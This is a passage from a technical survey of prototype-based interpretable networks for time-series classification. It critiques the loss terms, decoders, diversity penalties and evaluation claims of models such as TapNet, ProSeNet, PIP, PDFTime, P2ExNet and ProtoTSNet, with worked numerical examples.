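In the trained digit network, each prototype usually has a large negative weight for the class it looks like. For example, a prototype that looks like an 8 has a weight of −20.45 for class 8. This weight barely lowers the class 8 score of a test image close to the prototype, but greatly lowers the score of a distant one. Li and colleagues explain that the network reaches its label by ruling out the other classes, each because the image is far from some prototype. The explanation "this is a 6 because it looks like this 6" therefore omits most of the calculation.

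Expanding the squares shows what the prototypes contribute:

$$s_k=\Big(\sum_j w_{k,j}\Big)\lVert z\rVert^2-2\,z\cdot\sum_j w_{k,j}p_j+\sum_j w_{k,j}\lVert p_j\rVert^2 .$$

The network can label a series confidently even when the series is far from every prototype. For example, suppose prototypes A and B lie at 0 and 4 on a line, and each prototype's squared distance has a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the other. A series encoded at $z$ then scores $16-8z$ higher for A's class than for B's. This lead is 16 at prototype A but 96 at $z=-10$, which is far from both prototypes.

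In the formula, the prototypes affect the scores only through weighted sums. With at least $q+2$ prototypes in general position, a different set of prototypes with different weights can produce the same scores. The classification loss is then the same for both sets, so only $R_1$ and $R_2$ keep the prototypes near the data. The digit network has too few prototypes for this to apply in full, but the argument helps explain a later experiment with random prototypes.

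### Newborns' heartbeats as pictures

Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, applied this architecture to three datasets. The first, used to detect bradycardia, has 2,111 ECG strips from preterm infants in intensive care, each 15 seconds long with the event in the middle. Its classes are normal (above 100 beats per minute), mild (80 to 100), and moderate or severe (below 80). The second has 5,347 one-minute recordings of breathing, classified by the length of the pause between breaths: 1 to 3 seconds, 4 to 6 seconds, or longer. The third has 2,000 clips of four people saying the digits 0 to 9.

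The labels in the two medical datasets come from the time between peaks. The correct pattern is therefore known in advance, which makes the datasets good tests of an explanation. But a short program could reproduce the labels by finding the peaks and measuring the gaps, so an accuracy of 93% is less impressive than it sounds.

Gee and colleagues drew each waveform as an image and gave the network the pixels, because clinicians judge these events by looking at the trace. Images suit display but make reconstruction harder. If a heartbeat is a vertical line 20 pixels tall and the decoder draws it one column off, 40 pixels are wrong, for a squared error of 40. Omitting the beat gives an error of only 20. When two columns are equally likely to be correct, drawing both in half-strength grey gives the lowest expected error, 10. The reconstruction loss is therefore lower for a faint blur than for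 a sharp beat slightly out of place.

In a strip drawn 300 pixels wide, beats are 12 pixels apart at 100 per minute and 15 pixels apart at 80 per minute. The entire mild class lies between these two rates, so a three-pixel blur could hide the difference that determines the label.

### The diversity penalty

When classes overlap, Gee and colleagues found, the prototypes of the original network drift to the edge of the data and represent extreme cases. To spread them out, they added a fifth term to the loss, weighted by $\lambda_{pd}$:

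$$\frac{1}{\log d+\epsilon},\qquad d=\frac1m\sum_j\min_{i>j}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2 .$$

Here $d$ is roughly the average squared distance from a prototype to the nearest other prototype, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant meant to keep the calculation stable. With natural logarithms and a negligible $\epsilon$, the penalty falls as the prototypes move apart, as intended, from 1.44 at $d=2$ to 0.43 at $d=10$ and 0.22 at $d=100$.

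When $d<1$, the logarithm is negative, and so is the penalty. It is −1.44 at $d=0.5$ and approaches zero as the prototypes merge, so identical prototypes get a better value than well-separated ones. Gradient descent would still push prototypes apart, because the penalty decreases with $d$ on both sides of 1. But the penalty falls without limit as $d$ approaches 1 from below, then jumps to an arbitrarily large positive value just above 1. Prototypes that start close together would move towards this jump, where the penalty outweighs the rest of the loss. The constant $\epsilon$ only shifts the jump slightly.

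This probably did little harm in the published experiments. Gee and colleagues reduced their latent vectors to 500 dimensions before plotting them, so the original vectors had more than 500. If each of 500 coordinates is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, two random points have an average squared distance of about 83. The formula could fail in a latent space with fewer dimensions or a smaller range of values.

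A second weakness occurs at any scale. Because $d$ averages squared distances, the push on a pair of prototypes is proportional to the distance between them, so it is strongest for pairs that are already far apart and zero for identical ones. The average can also hide a duplicate. If ten nearest squared distances are all 100 and one drops to 0, the penalty rises only from 0.217 to 0.222.

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, use a penalty that avoids both problems:

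$$\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\;d_{\min}-\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert\big)^2 .$$

It is zero for any pair farther apart than a chosen distance $d_{\min}$ and pushes hardest on the closest pairs.

### Accuracy and diversity

Gee and colleagues measured the prototypes' diversity with two scores. The neighbour score is 1 if every prototype has a different nearest training example, and 0.94 if two of ten share one. The class score describes how well the prototypes cover the classes. The table shows their results for ten prototypes, with the spread over repeated runs. The first row is for the original network without the penalty.

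| $\lambda_{pd}$ | ECG accuracy (%) | Neighbour score | Class score | Respiration accuracy (%) | Neighbour score | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 ± 0.1 | 0.83 ± 0.04 | 0.78 ± 0.19 | 81.4 ± 3.6 | 0.96 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 500 | 92.7 ± 1.0 | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 82.3 ± 3.8 | 0.94 ± 0.09 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 92.4 ± 1.3 | 0.87 ± 0.11 | 0.89 ± 0.19 | 77.1 ± 0.6 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
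| 2,000 | 93.1 ± 0.4 | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 80.2 ± 2.5 | 0.97 ± 0.04 | 0.84 ± 0.23 |

On the ECGs, the best setting improves accuracy by one percentage point, more than the spread. But it is the best of three settings compared with a single baseline. The diversity scores come from the training epoch with the highest test accuracy, so the reported accuracies are probably also the highest reached on the test data during training.

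The respiration results show no convincing gain. The best setting beats the baseline by 0.9 points, but the spread is almost 4 points on either side, and the other two settings fall below the baseline. Gee and colleagues write that their model reached 82.3% accuracy with a perfect neighbour score, but in their table the setting with the perfect score has 77.1% accuracy, and the setting with 82.3% has a slightly worse neighbour score than the baseline. On the spoken digits, a weight of 500 increased diversity in every task, with accuracy similar to or slightly above the baseline.

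With the largest weight, every ECG run had prototypes for all three classes. The baseline's class score of 0.78 ± 0.19 is exactly what three runs would give if one covered all three classes and the other two each missed one. If that is how the score arose, a network with ten prototypes but none for one of the classes still labelled about 92% of strips correctly. This is possible because distances from the prototypes of two classes can identify the third by elimination. But for a recording of the missing class, there would be no curve of the right class to display.

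Gee and colleagues also report that the decoder drew prototypes almost perfectly when there were only a few, but that using many gave higher accuracy at the expense of noisier prototypes. They attribute this trade-off to the number of loss terms and suggest an encoder designed for one-dimensional series.

Their examples include two moderate or severe prototypes that differ in timing, which is a plausible and useful distinction. In one, the gap between beats grows gradually, and in the other there is a sudden long pause. They also found that neighbouring recordings in the latent space had similarly shaped beats even when their labels and heart rates differed, which they see as a sign that the network could help in studying physiology. But this is a problem for the explanation, because the network may score two strips as similar based on the shape of their beats when the label depends on the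 time between beats. Beat shape varies from one infant to another, so some of this grouping might simply reflect which infant each recording came from.

### The decoder's curve and the nearest recording

The network compares a recording with a latent vector $p$, which nobody can look at directly. A display can show the decoded curve $g(p)$ or the training recording $x^*$ whose encoding $z^*$ lies nearest to $p$. Gee and colleagues use both. The difference between them has two parts:

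$$g(p)-x^*=\big[g(p)-g(z^*)\big]+\big[g(z^*)-x^*\big].$$

The first bracket reflects the distance between the prototype and its neighbour, and the second is the decoder's error on the neighbour. The two displays match if the prototype lies close to a real recording and the decoder reproduces that recording well. They can differ noticeably if the prototype lies between two groups of recordings or outside the data, or if the reconstruction is blurred.

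The diversity penalty can make the first part worse, because it pushes prototypes apart while $R_1$ pulls them towards the data. Gee and colleagues kept the original network's other settings, including a weight of 0.05 for $R_1$. With a penalty weight of 2,000, the diversity term would easily outweigh $R_1$ at the illustrative distance of $d=83$, because adding one unit to $d$ lowers the loss by about 1.2, while adding one unit to $R_1$ raises it by only 0.05.

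The two displays can both mislead even when they look alike. Suppose the encoder records only the peak height $h$ in a three-step series $(0,h,n)$ and ignores $n$. If half the training series end in a bump of height 1 and the rest end at 0, a decoder trained on squared error outputs the average, 0.5, as the last value. A prototype with height 3 then appears as (0, 3, 0.5), and its nearest recording might be (0, 2.9, 1). Both curves end in a bump that the encoder ignores. The same happened with the cars, whose decoded prototypes all had the same "average" colour. Li and colleagues concluded that colour was unimportant for recognising the angle, but they could see this only by comparing several prototypes, which a clinician looking at a single decoded heartbeat cannot do.

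A decoder can also leave out a feature the model uses. If it blurs beats spaced 12 pixels apart and beats spaced 15 pixels apart into the same grey band, two prototypes that the network separates look identical. This is the more serious failure of condition 1, because the reader can't find the missing feature by studying the curve.

Li and colleagues take their low reconstruction error on the digits as assurance that the decoder draws prototypes faithfully. But that error is measured on training images, and a prototype may lie some distance from all of their encodings. A more direct check is to re-encode the decoded curve and measure the distance between $f(g(p))$ and $p$. For the nearest-recording display, the check is to replace $p$ with $z^*$ and count how many labels change. Neither paper reports these checks.

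A display could also mark which features affect the match. In a similar approach for sleep recordings, *Prototype-based sleep micro-structure learning for explainable and robust multimodal recognition* reconstructs each prototype, estimates how relevant each feature is to the match, and lists only the features above a threshold, noting whether each is higher or lower than a baseline.

### A zero that counts against "zero"

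Even a perfectly faithful drawing of a prototype would not show how the final layer uses it. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks: Can a 1 Look Like a 0?* (2025) gives an example with handwritten digits. Its network stacks four prototype layers, and the distances measured in one layer are the input to the next. The network was 99.48% accurate at separating zeros from all other digits, but two of its four final prototypes decoded to shapeless clouds.

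The researchers then copied the four prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer, kept them fixed, and retrained the autoencoder and the final weights. Accuracy rose to 99.83%. One prototype now decoded to a clear 0, and its twelve nearest test images were all zeros that the network labelled correctly. But the final weights associated this prototype with the *other* class, with a probability of 66%.

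That percentage comes from applying a softmax to the negated weights, so the weight for "other" is lower than the weight for "zero" by $\ln(0.66/0.34)\approx0.66$. Moving an image away from this perfect-looking zero therefore makes the label "zero" *more* likely. The other three prototypes must outweigh this effect for the twelve nearby images. A display with the explanation "zero, because it resembles this zero" would get the direction of the prototype's effect wrong, although the effect is small per unit of distance.

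Li and colleagues had found a milder case in their own network. One prototype looks like a 2 but has weights of −4.82 for class 7 and −4.14 for class 8, compared with −2.69 for class 2. They suggest that the three classes share this prototype, and point out that the 2 looks like a 7 when its tail is hidden.

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* also reports retraining the network with prototypes fixed at random values. Accuracy was about the same, and the decoded prototypes were again sharp digits. The accuracy is less surprising given the weighted sums described earlier, because the final layer can compensate for badly placed prototypes and the encoder can rearrange the data around them. The sharp digits are more troubling because they show that a clear, realistic curve is not evidence that the network learned anything about that particular prototype.

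The reversed weight could occur just as easily with an ECG, because the final layer receives only distances, whatever the type of input. This example doesn't show how often it happens, since it involves one prototype in one two-class task, with prototypes taken from a different network. The error would also be harder to notice in an ECG, because a mild bradycardia prototype counting towards "normal" is less obviously wrong than a picture of a 0 counting towards "not 0".

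### Heartbeats without a decoder

Ming and colleagues removed the decoder from their network, ProSeNet, because a decoder may not produce meaningful sequences. Every four epochs, they replace each prototype with the nearest encoded training sequence, so every prototype can be shown as a real recording. They score matches by $e^{-d^2}$, much as the shapelet bottleneck model does, where $d$ is the prototype's distance from the encoded input. A distant prototype therefore adds almost nothing to any class's score, and an input far from every prototype can't get a confident label. Because the weights can't be negative, a close match never lowers a class's score. "Resembles" is thus a much better description of the calculation here. A match can still lower a class's *probability* by raising another class's score more.

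ProSeNet was tested on the MIT-BIH collection of annotated heartbeats, with about 87,000 beats for training and 21,000 for testing, in five groups. Each series is a single beat, which a recurrent network encodes. Removing prototypes with small weights left 23 of the original 30. Accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 98.0% for the same kind of recurrent network without prototypes and 97.5% for a convolutional one. About 83% of the beats are normal, according to *tf prosenet*, one developer's attempt to reproduce the model, so always predicting "normal" would give about 83% accuracy. In the reproduction, the final layer kept favouring the normal class, though the fault may lie in the new code. ProSeNet and the recurrent network differ more in precision averaged over the five groups (85.0% against 90.0%), but ProSeNet had the higher average recall (92.6% against 89.3%).

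One displayed prototype has the long flat stretch of a junctional escape beat, and another shows a premature ventricular contraction. Ming and colleagues write that two independent cardiologists verified that the network learned meaningful representations, but they do not describe what the cardiologists saw or were asked. Every prototype is a real heartbeat that at least two cardiologists had already annotated for the dataset, so the examples would be expected to look meaningful. The approval confirms that the selection is sensible, but it does not show that the network relies on the features a cardiologist would notice. Ming and colleagues also ran a controlled user study in which people chose the prototype most similar to an input, but it used restaurant reviews rather than heartbeats.

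A later network that detects atrial fibrillation has similar support. In *Prototype Learning for Medical Time Series Classification via Human–Machine Collaboration*, cardiac experts confirmed that its seven fibrillation prototypes show irregular waves where the four normal ones show P-waves, the small bumps before each beat. Networks without prototypes were still more accurate, although the new design narrowed the gap.

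### Drawings in place of curves

*PIP* (Ghods and Cook, 2022) shows prototypes as pictures, so readers don't have to interpret waveforms. Before training, someone draws a small picture for each class, such as a person climbing stairs for the class "walking upstairs" in motion-sensor recordings. The network has the same structure as the one by Li and colleagues, except that the decoder learns to turn each encoded recording into the picture for its class. After training, the decoder also turns the prototypes into pictures. A prototype near the border between "walking" and "walking upstairs" becomes a blend of the two pictures, which shows the reader that the network separates the two classes poorly.

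Thirty-five people, including 10 clinicians, tried to work out the model's prediction from different displays. They were right 90% of the time with the pictures, 79% with a decision tree and 35% with prototypes drawn as waveforms. They needed about 12 seconds with the pictures and 36 with the waveforms. On spoken Arabic digits, nobody found the correct answer from the waveforms.

The poor result for waveforms is the more important finding. It suggests that for many kinds of sensor data, people can't judge condition 3 by looking at the curves, because they don't recognise them. The good result for pictures is weaker evidence that participants understood the model. Each prototype had a similarity score above it, so participants only had to find the best score and name the activity in the drawing. They might have done as well with a class name in place of the drawing.

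A picture of someone on the stairs also doesn't show which movement in the sensor data led to the label. When Ghods and Cook removed the picture decoder, the error rate on the activity data went from 10.2% to 10.7%, a difference within the spread of the runs. The drawings are therefore almost independent of how the network classifies. The scores can also mislead. The program rescales the distances for each recording to run from 0 to 1, so some prototype is always at the matching end of the scale, even if the recording resembles none of them.

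Removing $R_1$ or $R_2$ increased the error far more. On a two-class dataset of engine recordings, removing either one raised the error from 15.5% to 48%, so in this network both terms were necessary for accuracy as well as for realistic prototypes. With all terms included, the average error over three datasets was 10.1%, compared with 4.2% for an ordinary residual network.

Ghods and Cook dispute the trade-off reported by Gee and colleagues, because adding up to five prototypes made their own prototypes no noisier and their model no more accurate. But their decoder has an easier task, because it produces the same few pictures for every recording, whereas Gee and colleagues' decoder had to place each heartbeat correctly.

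## Class prototypes for multivariate series: attention and channels

The prototypes of an autoencoder network are free parameters, so training needs extra loss terms to keep them near the data. *TapNet* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2020) avoids these terms by computing one prototype per class, as a weighted average of the class's encoded training examples. This suits the paper's main aim of learning from few labels, but the prototypes are much less suited to explanation, because an average of encodings is not a recording and the network has no decoder to convert it into a time series.

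### How TapNet builds a class prototype

TapNet first assigns the channels to random groups so that later layers can find patterns that involve several channels. With $m$ channels, $g$ groups and a scale factor $\alpha$, the program shuffles the channels afresh for each group and takes the first $\lfloor m\alpha/g\rfloor$. For six channels, three groups and $\alpha=1.5$, each group has three channels, for example (4, 5, 2), (1, 2, 6) and (3, 6, 4).

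A longer version of the paper, also by Zhang, Gao and colleagues and also called *TapNet*, lists the settings for every dataset. Most datasets, including the two-channel heart recordings, use three groups and $\alpha=1.5$. For those recordings, the formula gives each group a single channel, so no group combines channels. All three groups would draw the same channel a quarter of the time.

Each group of channels passes through three convolutional layers. The first has separate weights for each group, and the groups share the other two. The network then averages each filter's output over time, which discards the position of any pattern. A recurrent network also takes all the channels as input, so a channel missing from the groups still contributes. Two fully connected layers combine the averages and the recurrent network's output into a vector of 300 numbers.

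Let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the encoded training examples of class $k$. The attention step gives each one a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$a_i=\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},\qquad r_i=w_k^\top\tanh(V_kh_i).$$

The vector $w_k$ and the matrix $V_k$ are trainable, and each class has its own. The prototype is the weighted average $c_k=\sum_i a_ih_i$, and a new series $x$ belongs to class $k$ with probability

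$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2}}.$$

Suppose, for example, that the encoder represents a series by the height of its peak and the square of that height. A class has two training series with peaks of 1 and 3, so their encodings are (1, 1) and (3, 9). Attention scores of 0 and 1.1 give them weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the prototype is $0.25\,(1,1)+0.75\,(3,9)=(2.5,\,7)$. A new series with a peak of 2.5 has the encoding (2.5, 6.25), at a squared distance of 0.56 from the prototype. If its squared distance from the other class's prototype is 2.56, the first class gets a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 88\%$.

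A series always gets the label of its nearest prototype, so condition 4 holds. There are no final weights that could make a match with a prototype count against its class, as happened with the zero that counted against "zero". But as in the autoencoder network, a confident label does not require a close match. A series at squared distances of 100 and 104 from two prototypes gets the nearer one's label with 98% probability, the same as a series at 0 and 4.

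### Does it learn from few labels?

Zhang and colleagues argue that a classifier based on distances needs fewer labelled examples than an ordinary deep network. This is reasonable because the prototypes come directly from the training examples. But the attention step needs 301 parameters for every row of $V_k$, while an ordinary linear output layer would need only 301 per class. Any benefit must therefore come from restricting the prototypes to weighted averages, and Zhang and colleagues do not compare their network with one that uses a plain average or a linear layer. In the longer version, they do compare the network with and without channel groups, and find that grouping improved accuracy on 22 of 30 datasets.

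In the conference paper, Zhang and colleagues report experiments on 18 UEA datasets, but they compare TapNet with the eight other classifiers on only 15 of them. On those 15, they report that TapNet had an average rank of 1.15 and placed first or tied for first on 12. The next best method, WEASEL+MUSE, which counts symbolic patterns, had an average rank of 3.23.

Those 15 datasets favour TapNet. The longer version covers all 30, and on the other 15 TapNet came first or tied only twice. Its average rank over the whole archive was 3.1, against 3.57 for WEASEL+MUSE. Zhang and colleagues write that they excluded datasets with very long series, many channels or an unbalanced split between training and test data. This does not explain the choice very well, since they kept a traffic dataset with 963 channels and left out Libras and RacketSports, which have short series, few channels and even splits.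 TapNet was not the best method on either of those two. Małkus and colleagues later ranked TapNet slightly behind their own network.

The evidence on small training sets is weaker still. Zhang and colleagues' example is StandWalkJump, which has 12 training recordings. TapNet classifies six test recordings correctly (40.0%), and the next best methods classify five (33.3%). Handwriting is a better test, with 850 test series and 150 training series, or about six for each of its 26 classes. Zhang and colleagues report 35.7% accuracy there for TapNet and 60.7% for nearest-neighbour matching with dynamic time warping, which needs no training.

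TapNet probably learned almost nothing on SelfRegulationSCP2, the dataset whose signals may contain no information about the label, although its score of 55.0% was the highest in the comparison. The longer version lists a learning rate of $10^{-9}$ for this dataset. At that rate, 3,000 passes through the 200 training recordings would leave the encoder's weights close to their random starting values. With two classes and 180 test recordings, random guessing scores at least 55.0% about one time in ten.

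A semi-supervised version also uses recordings without labels. Each class gives attention weights $\tilde a_i$ to the unlabelled encodings $\tilde h_i$, and the prototype becomes

$$c_k=\frac{\sum_i a_ih_i+\sum_i\tilde a_i\tilde h_i}{\sum_i a_i+\sum_i\tilde a_i}.$$

Both sets of weights come from a softmax, so each adds up to 1 and the denominator is always 2. As written, the formula therefore gives unlabeled recordings half the total weight in every prototype, however few of them there are. These recordings usually come from the test set, so a patient's predicted label could depend on which other patients are in that set.

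On Handwriting, the extra data raised accuracy from 35.7% to 38.8%, or about 27 more test recordings labeled correctly. The gain was one to three recordings on three other datasets, and there was no gain on StandWalkJump.

### Showing the examples with the largest weights

Zhang and colleagues inspect their prototypes with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. On a dataset of handwritten characters, the map showed two of the 20 classes almost on top of each other, and the network did confuse them. The map is useful to a developer who wants to know where more training data would help, but it does not show what a prototype looks like. Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl (2021), in *Multi-Modal Prototype Learning for Interpretable Multivariable Time Series Classification*, write that TapNet "does not address interpretability".

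In the example above, no plot of a series could show the prototype exactly. Every series has an encoding of the form $(h,h^2)$, but the prototype is (2.5, 7), and $2.5^2=6.25$. So the network compares its input with a point that no possible series could produce. A decoder would still produce a curve for this point, but encoding that curve would give a different point.

A prototype can be illustrated with the training examples that have the largest attention weights. These are real recordings that shaped the prototype, but they are not necessarily close to it. Suppose three examples lie at 0, 10 and 11 on a line, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The prototype is their weighted average, 6.3, and the example with the largest weight is the farthest from it.

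A few examples may also account for only a small part of the prototype. An illustrative diagram in the longer version shows eight weights between 0.085 and 0.189, where equal weights would be 0.125, and the top three add up to less than half. The weights also do not depend on the new recording, so every patient with the same label would see the same examples.

There is a more accurate way to use them. For an encoded recording $z$, the squared distance to the prototype is exactly

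$$\lVert z-c\rVert^2=\sum_i a_i\lVert z-h_i\rVert^2-\sum_i a_i\lVert h_i-c\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum is the weighted average of the squared distances to the class's real examples. The second is the spread of those examples, which is the same for every new recording. A display could therefore list how much each training example adds to the distance, and the list would change from patient to patient.

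In the small example, the new series is at squared distances of 29.8 and 7.8 from the two real ones. The weighted average of these distances is 13.31, and subtracting the spread of 12.75 gives the 0.56 computed earlier. The series matches the class very well but isn't close to any of its members. It would be accurate to caption it as lying *between* these recordings, though that is harder to check by eye than a resemblance.

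The simple display would work if the attention put nearly all its weight on one example, because the prototype would then be nearly a real recording. TapNet's loss does not encourage this.

### A separate prototype for each channel

Even a good display of a TapNet prototype would not show which channels matter. The fully connected layers mix the outputs of all the groups, so none of the prototype's 300 numbers corresponds to a single channel. Showing one training example from the traffic dataset requires plotting 963 curves. Małkus and colleagues handle this with channel masks, which the next section covers.

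Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl keep the channels apart from the start. Each channel $k$ has its own recurrent encoder, which produces a vector $e_k$, and its own small set of prototypes. The network computes the similarity between $e_k$ and each of these *single-variable prototypes* $p$ as

$$\operatorname{sim}(e_k,p)=\frac{1}{\lVert e_k-p\rVert}.$$

It then joins the similarities from all channels into one list. A *multivariable prototype* is also a list of this kind. With two channels and two prototypes each, the list (high, low, low, high) means that the first channel resembles its first prototype and the second channel resembles its second. The network uses the same similarity formula to compare the recording's list with each multivariable prototype, and a final layer turns the results into a label.

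The reader can thus see which pattern in which channel belongs to a class. Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl display each single-variable prototype as the training series whose encoding in that channel is nearest to it. As with the autoencoder's prototypes, condition 1 holds only to the extent that this encoding is close to the learned vector. Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl also reuse the loss terms of Gee and colleagues, including a form of the diversity penalty that has the same fault.

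The model is trained in three stages because training everything together gave poor results. In the first stage, the encoders learn to place examples of the same class close together and examples of different classes far apart. The second stage trains the single-variable prototypes with a temporary output layer. The third trains the multivariable prototypes and the final layer while everything else stays fixed.

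Their main test is one of the few in this field where the correct explanation is known. They generated series with four channels, one of them irrelevant. Each of the other three contains one of four patterns, and each combination of patterns is a class, which makes $4^3=64$ classes with 100 series each. The network labelled all the test series correctly. It found one prototype for each pattern, and its 64 multivariable prototypes matched the 64 combinations. The entries for the irrelevant channel in these multivariable prototypes were low and uniform.

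This is good evidence that the method can recover a rule of this form, though the conditions were favourable: the network had exactly four prototypes per channel (chosen by validation) and one multivariable prototype per class. The test was also designed so that the pattern can occur anywhere in the first channel, but its position matters in the second. A reader cannot see this difference in the plots, because both prototypes appear as whole training series with a pattern at some position.

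In the Epilepsy dataset, a wristband records acceleration along three axes while people walk, run, saw or imitate a seizure. Accuracy was 94%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Three of the activities had one clear prototype per axis. The seizure class had two prototypes on the first axis and shared one of them with sawing, so that axis does little to separate the two classes. A single prototype for the whole recording would not show this overlap.

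The seizure class shows that averaging can cause trouble here too. According to Ghosal and Abbasi-Asl, each seizure recording has only one of the two patterns on the first axis. The multivariable prototype has entries for both, so it describes a recording that resembles both, and such a recording may not exist.

The similarity formula also grows without limit as the distance approaches zero. Distances of 0.01 and 0.02 give similarities of 100 and 50, while distances of 1 and 10 give 1 and 0.1. The similarities in the list therefore differ much more between two excellent matches than between a mediocre match and a poor one. Unless the program rescales these values, the multivariable comparison is most sensitive to differences too small for a reader to see.

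Separate encoders also make it hard to represent timing between channels. Suppose each of two channels has one peak at a random time, and the class depends on whether the peaks coincide. Neither channel alone contains information about the class, so the first training stage has nothing to learn from. The 64-class test avoids this problem because each pattern alone narrows the choice to 16 classes.

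### PDFTime and the "lossless link"

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework*, go back to a single encoder for all channels. Their network, PDFTime, uses convolutions at several time scales followed by a transformer. Each class has several prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and its score for an encoded series $z$ is

$$s=\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(z,\,p_k)/T},$$

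where $\cos$ is cosine similarity and a lower temperature $T$ gives the closest prototype more influence. There are two levels of prototypes during training, with two and three per class, but only the second level determines the prediction.

Gradient descent does not change the prototypes. They start as random vectors, and after a short warm-up the program moves each one slightly towards a weighted average $\tilde p$ of its class's encodings in the current batch:

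$$p\leftarrow\gamma p+(1-\gamma)\,\tilde p .$$

Late in training, $\gamma$ approaches 0.999, at which point an update still has 37% of its influence after 1,000 further updates. Because the encoder changes during those updates, the prototype averages encodings from many versions of the encoder, most of them outdated. TapNet's attention weights identify the recordings that contribute to each prototype, but PDFTime has no such list.

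Song and colleagues nevertheless claim "a direct and lossless link between latent reasoning and physical signals". They plot prototypes next to original series, but they describe no decoder or other method for turning a prototype into a curve. The link can hardly be lossless, because a recording in the traffic dataset contains 138,672 numbers and the model works with vectors of 128. They are more cautious when discussing limitations, and acknowledge that "the temporal feature extraction process itself remains implicit". In other words, the prototypes explain how the network gets from an encoding to a label, but not which pattern in which channel produced the encoding.

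Their experiments suggest that the unexplained part does most of the work. On ten UEA datasets, PDFTime averaged 78.3%, and 71.3% on Handwriting, about twice TapNet's score. With an ordinary linear output layer in place of the prototypes, the average fell by 2.9 percentage points. With a simple linear embedding in place of the convolutions, it fell by 9.7. (They used one random seed, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.)

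In another variant, Song and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, which keeps every prototype at its random starting position throughout training. Average accuracy was 76.7%, higher than with the linear layer (75.4%) or with prototypes trained by gradient descent (76.1%). As with the random digit prototypes in the previous section, the encoder can arrange the classes around fixed prototypes. On a t-SNE map, such a prototype could appear in the middle of its class and look like a summary of it.

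## Prototypical segments copied from training data

The prototypes in TapNet and PDFTime are points in latent space that need not correspond to any recording. ProtoPNet, an image network that Chen and colleagues published in 2019, avoids this in much the same way as ProSeNet. It periodically replaces each learned prototype with the nearest encoded piece of a training example, a step called *projection*.

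ProtoPNet also compares parts of an input rather than the whole input. Its encoder turns a photograph into a grid of vectors, one per region, and the network scores each prototype by its best match on the grid. A linear layer then turns these scores into class scores. For a time series, the encoder would instead produce a sequence of vectors, one per segment.

### P2ExNet: local prototypes with a decoder

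*P2ExNet* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2020) combined ProtoPNet's local comparisons with the autoencoder of Gee and colleagues. The user chooses the prototypes' length. The network compares the prototypes with segments of the encoded series, takes the reciprocals of the smallest distances as similarities, and weights these similarities to score each class.

The loss has seven terms. Five come from the earlier networks: classification, reconstruction, two terms that keep prototypes and data close together, and a diversity penalty. The penalty uses $\log(1+d)$ instead of $\log d$, which removes the jump at $d=1$ in Gee and colleagues' version. The other two terms, from ProtoPNet, pull encoded segments towards prototypes of their own class and push them away from those of other classes.

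P2ExNet, however, omits projection. Its prototypes stay where gradient descent puts them, and the display shows either the decoder's output or the nearest real segment. Condition 1 can therefore fail in the same two ways as in the autoencoder networks. Mercier and colleagues measured the latent distance from each prototype to the nearest real segment in networks with and without a decoder. The distance was smaller with the decoder on five of eight datasets and larger on three. But the networks were trained separately, so their latent distances may not be on the same scale.

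P2ExNet was about as accurate as a similar network with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes. Each network was more accurate on four datasets, and P2ExNet's average accuracy was 0.24 percentage points higher. Its accuracy ranged from 6.0 points lower than the other network's, on a dataset of anomalies, to 7.1 points higher, on recordings of electrical devices.

Mercier and colleagues also replaced parts of test series with decoded prototypes and ran the network again. This comes close to the re-encoding check that the autoencoder papers omitted, because it tests the drawn curve and not just the latent vector. On PenDigits, replacing 69% of the data with a prototype left 99.3% of predictions unchanged when the prototype was of the predicted class, but only 8.8% when it was of another class.

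The drawings clearly carry information about the class. But with two-thirds of the series replaced, the network was mostly classifying the prototype, so the test is weak evidence of whether the original segment mattered. On some datasets, the prototypes being compared also replaced very different amounts of data. For handwritten characters, prototypes of the predicted class replaced 18% of the data, and those of other classes replaced 53%.

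### How ProtoTSNet scores a recording

Małkus and colleagues' ProtoTSNet reintroduces projection and adapts the encoder to recordings with many channels. The channels of a sensor recording may be largely unrelated, unlike the red, green and blue values of a pixel, which are usually related. Some channels may be pure noise.

The program makes 32 copies of the recording and sets a different random selection of channels to zero in each. With $d$ channels and a *reception* parameter $r$, each copy keeps $\lfloor rd\rfloor$ channels. For example, each copy keeps five of ten channels when $r=0.5$.

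Cross-validation chose $r$ from 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, but the choice makes little difference when there are few channels. With two channels, as in the heart recordings, the last three values all keep one. With three channels and $r=0.25$, the formula keeps none, yet cross-validation chose this setting for EthanolConcentration. Perhaps the program keeps at least one channel, but accuracy on that dataset was 29.4% with four classes, not much better than guessing.

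Each copy passes through its own group of convolution filters, which produces one number per time step. This *grouped convolution* prevents information in one copy from reaching the filters of another. A final $1\times1$ convolution replaces the 32 numbers at each time step with 32 weighted sums of them. The encoded series $Z$ thus has 32 rows and one column per time step.

A prototype $P_j$ has 32 rows and $L$ columns. It slides along $Z$ much as a shapelet slides along a raw series. At position $t$, the squared distance is

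$$D_{j,t}=\lVert Z_{[t:t+L-1]}-P_j\rVert^2,$$

and the similarity of the whole recording to the prototype is

$$s_j=\max_t\;\log\frac{D_{j,t}+1}{D_{j,t}+\epsilon}.$$

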